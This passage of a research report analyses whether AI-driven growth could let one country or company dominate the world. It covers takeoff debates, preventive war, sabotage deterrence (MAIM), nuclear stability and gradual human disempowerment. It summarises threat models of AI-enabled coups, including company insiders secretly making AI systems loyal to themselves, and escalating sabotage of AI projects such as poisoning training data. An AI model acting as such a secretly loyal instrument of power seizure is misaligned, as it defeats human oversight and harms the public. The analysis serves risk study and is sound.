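Another participant objected that a project wouldn't have to produce more than everyone else, because it could aim to control the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that a dominant company was more likely to lose its assets to force than to succeed in taking assets from others. He made an exception for sudden changes in what is valuable. If AI research unexpectedly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 percent. A slow change would matter much less, since others would have time to invest in AI research too.

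### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs

The scenario looks more like a gradual takeoff, because companies need time to put AI to work in a third or more of the economy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to gain such an advantage.

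He starts with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moved 10 times as fast, 30 years of change would take three years, and at 100 times as fast, about four months.

No country got 30 years ahead of all the others. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thinks one AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up tenfold just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Kokotajlo also doubts that a company would have to reveal its ideas by selling products,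 since investors may cover its losses for years.

He describes a simple model in which every project uses all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it discovers new ones slightly faster. Its stock of secrets therefore grows faster than any rival's, even though the rest of the world together discovers far more.

#### The mistake he found

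In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year before takeoff, and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. A 30-year lead, which Kokotajlo considers decisive, would require 3,000 secret ideas. Once everyone gains ideas 10 times as fast, a rival needs only three years to gain 3,000, so a three-year lead becomes decisive. But the leader's 300 secret ideas now put it less than four months ahead. To remain three years ahead, it must have increased its stock of secret ideas tenfold.

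If every project kept all its discoveries secret, this would happen automatically, because the rival would follow the same path three years later. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too. The leader's stock of secrets then grows slowly while the pace of discovery rises, so its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that this makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely when many projects share in the takeoff, nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

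Kokotajlo still thinks that a short lead would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that leads of a few months to three years are common. He also thinks that a company that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get that advantage, though he guessed this figure rather than deriving it from the model. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company might gain control of a government instead of fighting it.

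Secrecy is harder in this scenario because a company whose AI does a third of the economy's work has millions of customers, and rivals can study each product it sells. The company could protect its lead by selling older systems and keeping the best for its own research, but then AI's share of GDP would be a poor measure of how far ahead it was.

### How a lead turns into a larger share of output

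A difference in growth rates must last a long time to make one economy dominant. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI makes one grow by 20 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. The first produces 65 percent of their joint output after 4 years and 82 percent after 10. If the second economy adopts the same AI after four years and also starts growing by 20 percent, the first economy's share stays at 65 percent.

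The result differs if the second economy follows the same path as the first but starts later. The table shows the leader's share of combined output when both grow at the same steady rate.

| Growth of both economies | Leader one year ahead | Leader three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 51% | 52% |
| 30% a year | 57% | 69% |
| 100% a year (one doubling) | 67% | 89% |
| 1,500% a year (four doublings) | 94% | over 99.9% |

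The leader's share stays constant at any steady growth rate, even a very high one. If growth accelerates, both economies move down the table, and the leader's share rises even though its lead in time has not grown.

### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world

Davidson applies this effect to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He asks whether growth alone, without military action, could give one country a decisive strategic advantage.

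He assumes AI that can do both mental and physical work. The feedback loop between output and AI workers then makes growth *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In his illustration, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the country's initial output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant. If country A starts with an output of 2, country B starts with 1, and k is 0.02, then A initially grows at 4 percent a year and B at 2 percent.

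| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 96% |

B takes 25 years to reach A's starting output and stays 25 years behind A throughout. The formula gives A infinite output in year 25, so it can describe growth only until some limit slows A down. After that, B could start to catch up.

Growth has to become very fast for one country to dominate in this way. In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the size of the smaller economy.

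#### Trade

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, tried to outgrow everyone else on its own, the other countries could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

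Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow all other countries. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If AI raised US output eightfold relative to the rest of the world, the US share would be about 72 percent. The same rise would give China about 67 percent. The British precedent is weak evidence, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a very small share. A bloc of the United States and its allies would need much less relative growth, since by Davidson's figures it already produces slightly more than half of world output.

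Cutting off trade would also be expensive. The most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and no country could quickly replace the whole supply chain. Davidson imagines that output in every country might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept this, or separate from the others gradually, because fast growth would soon make up the loss. But growth would have to be extremely fast. An economy that doubles every year would recover in 19 months, while one that grows by 15 percent a year would need almost eight years.

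#### Copying

Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. AI companies reveal a lot just by announcing and selling their products. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers and take apart chips and robots.

To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to fellow democracies. He thinks it is more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export restrictions to outgrow authoritarian countries.

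He also expects much of the new production to take place outside the leading country. AI that can only do cognitive work is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. US-built AI might show German workers how to make robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for that work, the German companies might keep most of the profit. The robots would count towards German GDP, and Germany could tax them.

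So far, AI has spread quickly. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) cites a Microsoft report that found that only seven countries had models among the world's best 200, but that the last of the seven was just 11 months behind the United States. The United States accounted for only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT.

Older technologies spread much more slowly in some places than in others. Income per person in Britain was about 5 times as high as in Mali in 1800 and is now about 25 times as high, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). But Britain never outgrew the whole world, because the United States, Germany and Japan industrialised too. A leading country can dominate only if it stays ahead of the countries that copy fastest.

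RAND, a US research institute, describes two views of human-level AI. In one, rivals eventually catch up with the leader, and only the timing is uncertain. In the other, AI differs from past technologies in ways that could let a leader pull ahead permanently.

Kokotajlo holds the second view. In reply to Davidson's article, he argued that people would still take months or years to work out how a new product was made. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as technology does today, the product would be obsolete before anyone could copy it. He also expected leaks and spying to become rarer once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the secrets.

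Davidson answered that other countries would use AI to speed up their copying too. Kokotajlo thought AI that was six months behind would be far too slow to help. Davidson agreed this was plausible if AI research accelerated as sharply as Kokotajlo expects. But he argued that software improvements must eventually level off, and that other countries would then get equally good AI and still have time to catch up if the leader needs many years to build enough factories and robots.

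They therefore disagree mostly about physical production. Kokotajlo thinks a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead in AI, if no one attacked it or cut off its trade. To do so, it would have to own more than half of the world's useful factories and machines by the time others had comparable AI. He also expects the leader to sabotage its rivals to gain time. Davidson considers the possibility of sabotage one of Kokotajlo's best arguments.

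#### The danger of setting a precedent

Members of a bloc might hesitate to outgrow everyone else because some of them could later be outgrown by the rest of the bloc. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would stop them. A shared ideology could keep the bloc together, and if the leader is a single country, its government can prevent a split.

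#### Resources in space

Davidson's other argument doesn't depend on superexponential growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the rest could become vastly richer than all others. If countries claimed this energy in proportion to their output, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the energy, and its share of output would stay the same. But a temporary lead could become permanent. A country that reached 90 percent of world output through better technology would normally lose ground once others caught up, but it could keep its position if it had also claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy. The leader's share would rise only if being first brought an extra advantage, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

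This argument depends on technology far more advanced than the scenario implies. An economy with AI at 40 percent of GDP might have no use for energy in space.

Overall, Davidson thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

### Whether a company could do it

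Davidson thinks a single company could outgrow the world, but considers this less likely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another company caught up.

Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months to overtake everyone else would have to double its factories and robots every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrives, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later decided that AI might already be well beyond human level when this race began, which made monthly doubling more plausible, but he still thinks the company would probably fail.

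Existing companies could also demand a large part of the gains. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and sell to the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leading company could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson replies that some of the data is on machines without an internet connection or in people's heads, and that starting again with the suppliers would take many months.

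### How far the scenario would take a leader

If AI reaches 30 to 50 percent of GDP in one country while the others grow as they would have without AI, how much that country gains on them depends on the change in its total output. Output can fall, stay flat or rise, depending on unemployment and prices.

| Leader's output compared with no AI | Share if it started at 50% | Share if it started at 25%, like the United States |
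|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 42% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.4 | 58% | 32% |
| 3.5 | 78% | 54% |

If AI only replaces workers who then produce nothing, the leading country's share of world output doesn't rise. With fixed prices, even the largest gain leaves the United States at about a third. Only the example with falling prices takes it past half, the share that Davidson's argument requires.

For one country or company to outgrow all others, growth would have to keep accelerating, as it does in Davidson's argument, where AI can do nearly all work. If AI's share of GDP stops at 40 percent, the feedback is too weak to make the leader's share of world output rise without limit.

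A leader can also gain share while world output stays flat, by selling AI that replaces workers in other countries. Suppose AI running in the United States takes over 40 percent of the work in every country, customers pay as much for it as they used to pay the workers, and the displaced workers find no new jobs. World output then stays the same, but other countries' share of it falls from 75 to 45 percent and the US share rises from 25 to 55 percent.

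This gain happens once and ends when AI stops taking over work. It would be smaller if competition pushed AI's price down. It would also be smaller if the AI ran in data centres abroad, because its output would then count towards other countries' GDP, even if some of the profit went to US owners.

### Who owns the AI

The scenario gives AI's share of GDP but not how many companies own the AI. The table shows the share of world output that one owner's AI would produce.

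| Ownership | AI at 40% of world GDP | AI at 40% of US GDP only |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns all the AI | 40% | 10% |
| One company owns a quarter of it | 10% | 2.5% |
| Five companies own equal parts | 8% each | 2% each |

A company that owned all the AI in the world would produce half of world output only at the top of the scenario's 30 to 50 percent range. If thousands of businesses ran freely available models on their own machines, no owner would be much larger than the rest.

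Ownership of AI chips is already concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rented abroad. According to Epoch AI, the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent in late 2025.

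But the owners rent out much of this computing power and don't receive all the income from it. In the earlier example of the coding assistant, the cloud provider kept only $30 of the customer's $100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five AI developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total.

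That could change within a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power grows fourfold each year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total supply of chips.

Concentrated ownership of AI matters more if AI's output is growing quickly. If one company owned all the AI, and AI produced 40 percent of world GDP, the company would pass half of world output in less than five months if AI output tripled every year and the rest of the economy stood still. If AI output grew by 30 percent a year and everything else by 3 percent, passing half would take about 21 months. But if five equal companies shared the AI and grew at the same rate, none of them could ever produce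 more than a fifth of world output.

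## Whether rivals would attack or be deterred

A country that expects a rival to become unbeatable may attack while it still has a chance of winning. A shift in power can therefore cause a war long before any country is strong enough to dominate the rest of the world.

### The commitment problem

War is so destructive that two countries can usually both gain by agreeing to whatever division a war would probably have produced. In his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A rising country can promise not to use its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. The declining country expects a worse deal every year, so it may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that this happens when shifts in power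 are large and rapid.

Suppose two countries compete for a region that brings the same benefits every year. The declining country would win a war with probability p this year and q next year. The winner keeps the region for good, and the war costs the declining country a fraction c of the region's total value. To keep the peace, the rising country can give up all of this year's benefits, but from next year it will offer only what its rival could gain by fighting then. If the declining country discounts future benefits at a rate of r a year, attacking now pays if:

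p − q > r × (1 + c − p)

With even odds, a war that costs a tenth of the region's value and a discount rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.03, so the declining country gains by attacking if its chance of winning is falling by more than 3 percentage points a year. A costlier war raises this threshold, and if c is larger than p, the country never gains by attacking.

To apply this here, suppose that two countries start with equal output, that only one of them reaches the scenario, and that each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output.

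| Leader's output compared with no AI | Rival's final share | Average yearly fall over 4 years | Average yearly fall over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 1.4 | 42% | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 3.5 | 22% | 6.9 points | 0.9 points |

Only the 3.5-fold rise passes the threshold, and only if it takes less than about ten years. Leaders who care more about the distant future attack sooner. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the threshold is 1.2 points a year, and a 1.4-fold rise over four years also passes it. If both countries reached the scenario together, neither would have this reason to attack.

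The formula comes from theory, and output is only a rough guide to who would win a war. Leaders tempted to attack a rival preventively have often held back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built large nuclear forces.

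### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to try sabotage before they consider war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply. They describe a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI project is doing.
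2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training data or the model, so that the finished AI performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles destroy data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think rivals would probably not need missiles. Burying data centres would offer little protection because hackers and insiders could still get in. It could also make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

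A single rival can sabotage an AI project if it fears that the project's owner will dominate everyone or that people will lose control of the AI. A government that expects sabotage therefore has less reason to race for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists. They think governments can make it stable by agreeing in advance on what each step means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

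The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power has to carry out its threat only after someone attacks it, while under MAIM a government has to strike first every time a rival gets too close. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It showed that sabotage can work against a weaker country, but not that two great powers could threaten each other with it for years without a war. The claim that MAIM would be stable therefore rests mostly on analogy.

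### Problems with the threat of sabotage

Rivals would need to know how far a project had progressed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, that an adversary may be unable to see advances made inside a small data centre. Outsiders can also misjudge the pace of progress, as the AI Futures forecasters did before METR's visit to Anthropic.

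*Superintelligence Strategy* answers this problem partly by arguing that spying is easy, because one unknown flaw in a phone or messaging app would expose the work of most AI companies. It also suggests that AI systems could one day check whether a data centre was following the rules without revealing its secrets. However, companies could improve their security, and the paper calls AI inspection speculative.

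Even with good information, governments might not agree on what justifies an attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way. Inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spare data centres that only serve customers, but their owners might be able to switch the chips to training a more dangerous model. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a country could redirect its computing power in an emergency. Deciding when an attack is justified would be particularly hard in this scenario, because AI's share of GDP could rise from 20 to 40 percent without any single event that called for one.

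Sabotage could also lead to war. Suppose an attack has an even chance of preventing a loss of 10 units, while a war would mean a loss of 100. Ignoring the resources spent on the attack, it is worthwhile only if the chance of starting a war is below 5 percent. If the attacker thinks its survival is at stake and expects to lose 100 rather than 10, it can accept any risk of war below 50 percent. A strong belief that AI will give its owner complete domination could therefore make even very dangerous sabotage seem worthwhile.

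Secrecy makes such a crisis harder to manage. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection as Brundage, notes that a threat to punish attackers is weak if nobody can tell who they are. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A government might also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that an agreed series of steps would prevent such misunderstandings, but this would help much less with attacks that nobody admits to than with open ones.

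Rivals' threats to sabotage a country's AI are more believable before AI reaches 30 to 50 percent of GDP than after. Once AI produced 40 percent of the country's output, disabling it would be an attack on the whole economy, and the victim would be more likely to retaliate with force than it would after limited sabotage. Rivals that bought AI services from the same data centres would also hurt themselves. If thousands of data centres could run copies of the same systems, destroying a few would achieve little.

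Attacks on data centres already happen in ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Such attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but not whether a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI project.

Some critics would rather not depend on such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive its rival's progress would have less reason to attack. But protecting a whole AI industry would be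 expensive, and attackers could look for its weakest point.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues' book, Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let anyone conquer a nuclear-armed country. He argues that the leader in AI would have to either destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them, and he considers both unlikely.

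A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons that an attacker must destroy separately. If each attempt has a 99 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one weapon survives. At 99.9 percent, the chance is still about 10 percent. Because the attacker couldn't rehearse the strike under real conditions, it couldn't be confident that its success rate was 99.9 percent rather than 99.

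A rival could also make the task harder by using decoys, disconnecting its nuclear controls from outside networks or moving submarines into large lakes. If missile defences improved greatly, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country or place them under the sea. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

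If Fearon is right, economic growth gives a country much less power over its nuclear-armed rivals than the shares of output in the earlier table suggest. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. A country whose economy grew 3.5-fold would face the same danger in invading a nuclear-armed rival, so such rivals would have less reason to fear decline. Attacking the country would also be far too dangerous for them if it had nuclear weapons itself. In the formula, c would be much larger than p.

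The history of the past eighty years supports the claim that nuclear weapons protect weak countries from stronger ones. The claim that AI won't change this depends on theories about what even very intelligent machines can't predict or test. Serious conflict is also possible under deterrence. In a crisis over a place such as Taiwan, each side might accept a growing risk of nuclear war to make the other back down. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on their behalf would have much less protection.

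### The answer from people who expect a fast takeoff

People who expect a fast takeoff doubt that rivals would have time for Fearon's countermeasures. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could speed up all military research and produce several inventions that weaken nuclear deterrence. It might reveal the position of every submarine, locate mobile launchers or make missile defence work. The leading state might also gain a great advantage without damaging its rival's nuclear forces, for example through a cyberattack that destroyed critical infrastructure.

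Pruet and colleagues describe how quickly this could upset military plans. If AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030, that research will advance by a century by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve new nuclear missile submarines. Before the last one was deployed, detection technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of the submarines' working lives. Pruet and colleagues present this as an illustration and report that experts disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up science.

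Fearon replies that after a discovery, the leader would still have to build the sensors and missiles, train people or robots to use them, and fit them into its armed forces. The outcome would depend on whether the leader could build an effective first-strike force faster than its rival could hide or add weapons. Decoys and better hiding places may be quicker to prepare than a worldwide detection network. But if AI-run factories could produce such a network within months, a rival that hadn't prepared might be too late.

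A cyberattack on nuclear command systems wouldn't need new factories. Fearon expects its effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. He concedes he has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders. Predictions about such abilities depend on what superintelligence could invent, rather than on the theory of war or history. The percentages in the scenario are almost no help in predicting those inventions.

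### What leaders believe

A government could start a war over an advantage that AI would never have given its rival. Mueller therefore argues that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the real pace of progress. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty can lead leaders to attack because the danger could be enormous, or to hold back because they don't know how large or how near it is.

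Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, consider three ways such fears could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a country that already has such AI expects a better chance of winning. But in the most obvious precedent, the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

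Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that RAND's research on preventive attack raises a dilemma, because warning governments about very powerful AI could make war more likely, but keeping them uninformed would leave them unprepared. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American progress. It could wait for the United States to make the first breakthroughs, then copy them and try to put them to better use. Spying would then be more valuable to China than sabotage.

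### Reaching the scenario in four years or thirty

Pruet and colleagues compare two ways a country might stay ahead in AI. The weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits come gradually, but it has a stronger reason to attack first if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive. They argue that a government is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. OpenAI has an interest in how governments see AI, but this conclusion follows from the same logic as the commitment problem.

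In the example where output rises 3.5-fold, the rival's yearly loss of power stays well below the 3-point threshold if the change takes thirty years instead of four. A slower change also gives rivals more time to protect their nuclear forces and copy the leader's technology. Copying can make the loss of power temporary, which gives a rival less reason to start a war. If the rival followed the leader's four-year path 11 months behind, the current lag of the slowest country with leading AI models, its share of their combined output would fall from 50 to about 43 percent and then recover. Without copying, its share would fall to 22 percent and stay there.

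Brundage notes that past arms control agreements required years of negotiation and research on how to verify compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences only in 1972, 27 years after the first nuclear weapons. Four years might be too short for an equally ambitious agreement on AI. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could give rivals a reason to cooperate. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Talks could reduce misunderstandings, but they wouldn't solve the commitment problem unless they led to limits that each side could verify and that remained in force as one side grew stronger.

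In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps disagrees that slower is necessarily safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments don't know how capable their rivals' AI is. A faster and more open race could leave less time for governments to misjudge each other. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a country that expects a decisive lead has good reason to hide its progress.

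Even a thirty-year path could include a sudden shift in power. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning. If one side's AI can see a few moves further ahead than the other's, it may be able to set traps that its opponent can't detect. A small improvement in AI could then bring a large military advantage in a single year while AI's share of GDP rose by only one percentage point.

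## Whether mass unemployment would change who holds power inside a country

Power could also become unstable inside a country, even if its economy isn't growing and no rival threatens it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI produced 30 to 50 percent of GDP and 30 to 50 percent of the workforce were out of work, governments and companies would need many people less.

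Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies through many small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence companies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because companies and governments can't function without their labour. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human labour.

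### How people lose influence over the economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so companies mostly make what households want. Households can spend because most of them earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this link gradually:

1. Companies that replace people with AI undercut those that don't, so reluctant employers have to follow. Employers also face payroll taxes and safety rules for people, but few equivalents for AI.
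2. Displaced workers lose their income, and unions lose the power to stop production.
3. People and employers invest less in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes human workers even less competitive.
4. Companies make less for households and more for whoever has money, including other AI businesses.

People might still become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people couldn't afford necessities.

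The argument that workers would lose power is strongest when AI can do nearly all work, and this scenario stops short of that. With AI at 40 percent of GDP, workers would still earn about a third of national income, and those with jobs could still halt much of the economy by striking. But they could lose bargaining power before AI can do nearly all work if their employers could credibly threaten to replace them too.

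### How the state comes to need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive. AI could also replace officials, who use their own judgement when applying the law, and police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

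Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and a coup can fail if they refuse. A small group whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer supporters. The group might be a government's own leaders, or people at an AI company who had secretly made its systems loyal to them.

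The unemployment rate is a poor guide to this danger. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, equal to less than 1 percent of its labour force. AI could replace most of them without noticeably raising unemployment. It could also replace half of all office workers while the army was still made up of people.

People's losses of influence over the economy and over the state can make each other worse. Companies that profit from AI can lobby against rules that protect jobs, and weaker rules let them replace more people. If the government pays the unemployed to make up for lost wages, it becomes the main source of income for millions of people whose taxes it no longer needs. They then depend more on the state just as it has less reason to listen to them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Competition between countries also discourages limits on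 AI, since a country that imposes them may fall behind.

There is historical evidence for several of these links. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence public policy and public attitudes for decades. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely the whole process is or how long it would take, but they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

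### States that live on oil

The closest existing comparison is with *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Researchers disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Haber and Menaldo (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2008) criticised earlier studies for comparing different countries, because an oil-rich country may be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They tracked changes within each country over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals wasn't associated with damage to democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

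Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed the data, which go back to 1800, in *The Big Oil Change*. The version published in 2014 concludes that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments began to collect it themselves. A later reanalysis that estimated missing data, instead of leaving out incomplete cases, supports Andersen and Ross.

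If they are right, who gains power depends on whether the government controls the income from AI. AI profits that stay with companies would make those companies powerful. A government would start to resemble an oil state only once it collected much of the profit, for example to support the unemployed.

However, this research is weak evidence about established democracies, because Andersen and Ross found an effect on countries that might have become democratic and didn't. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. The comparison could also understate the danger from AI, because oil only reduces a government's need for taxes, while AI might also do the work of police officers and soldiers.

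### What it would cost to replace lost wages

A simple budget shows how far a government might come to depend on AI's owners. Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, roughly as in the extreme case modelled by Korinek and colleagues. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculate that EU countries in 2023 taxed labour income at an average of 37.0 percent and capital income at 19.6 percent. The example also assumes that:

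- total output and revenue from other taxes stay the same;
- everyone had a job before, and 30 percent of the workforce now has none;
- each unemployed person receives half of what an average worker used to cost an employer, free of tax.

The payment equals about 79 percent of average take-home pay, because taxes and social contributions used to take 37 percent of the cost of employing a worker. Together, the payments cost 9 percent of GDP (0.3 × 0.5 × 60).

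| Percent of GDP | Before | After, same tax rates | After, higher capital tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour income | 22.2 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Tax on capital income | 7.8 | 10.8 | 22.4 |
| Total from both | 30.0 | 27.4 | 39.0 |
| Payments to the unemployed | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Left for everything else | 30.0 | 18.4 | 30.0 |

At the old tax rates, revenue would fall by 2.6 percent of GDP even if output didn't change. To make up for this and pay the unemployed, the government would have to raise the tax on capital income from 19.6 to about 41 percent. If half the workforce were unemployed, the payments would cost 15 percent of GDP and the capital income tax rate would be about 52 percent.

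So transfers could replace most lost wages, but AI's owners would have a strong reason to resist them. With the tax at 41 percent, owners would keep about 33 percent of GDP after tax, almost the same as before AI. The government would also depend less on workers, because labour's share of the revenue from these two taxes would fall from 74 to 43 percent.

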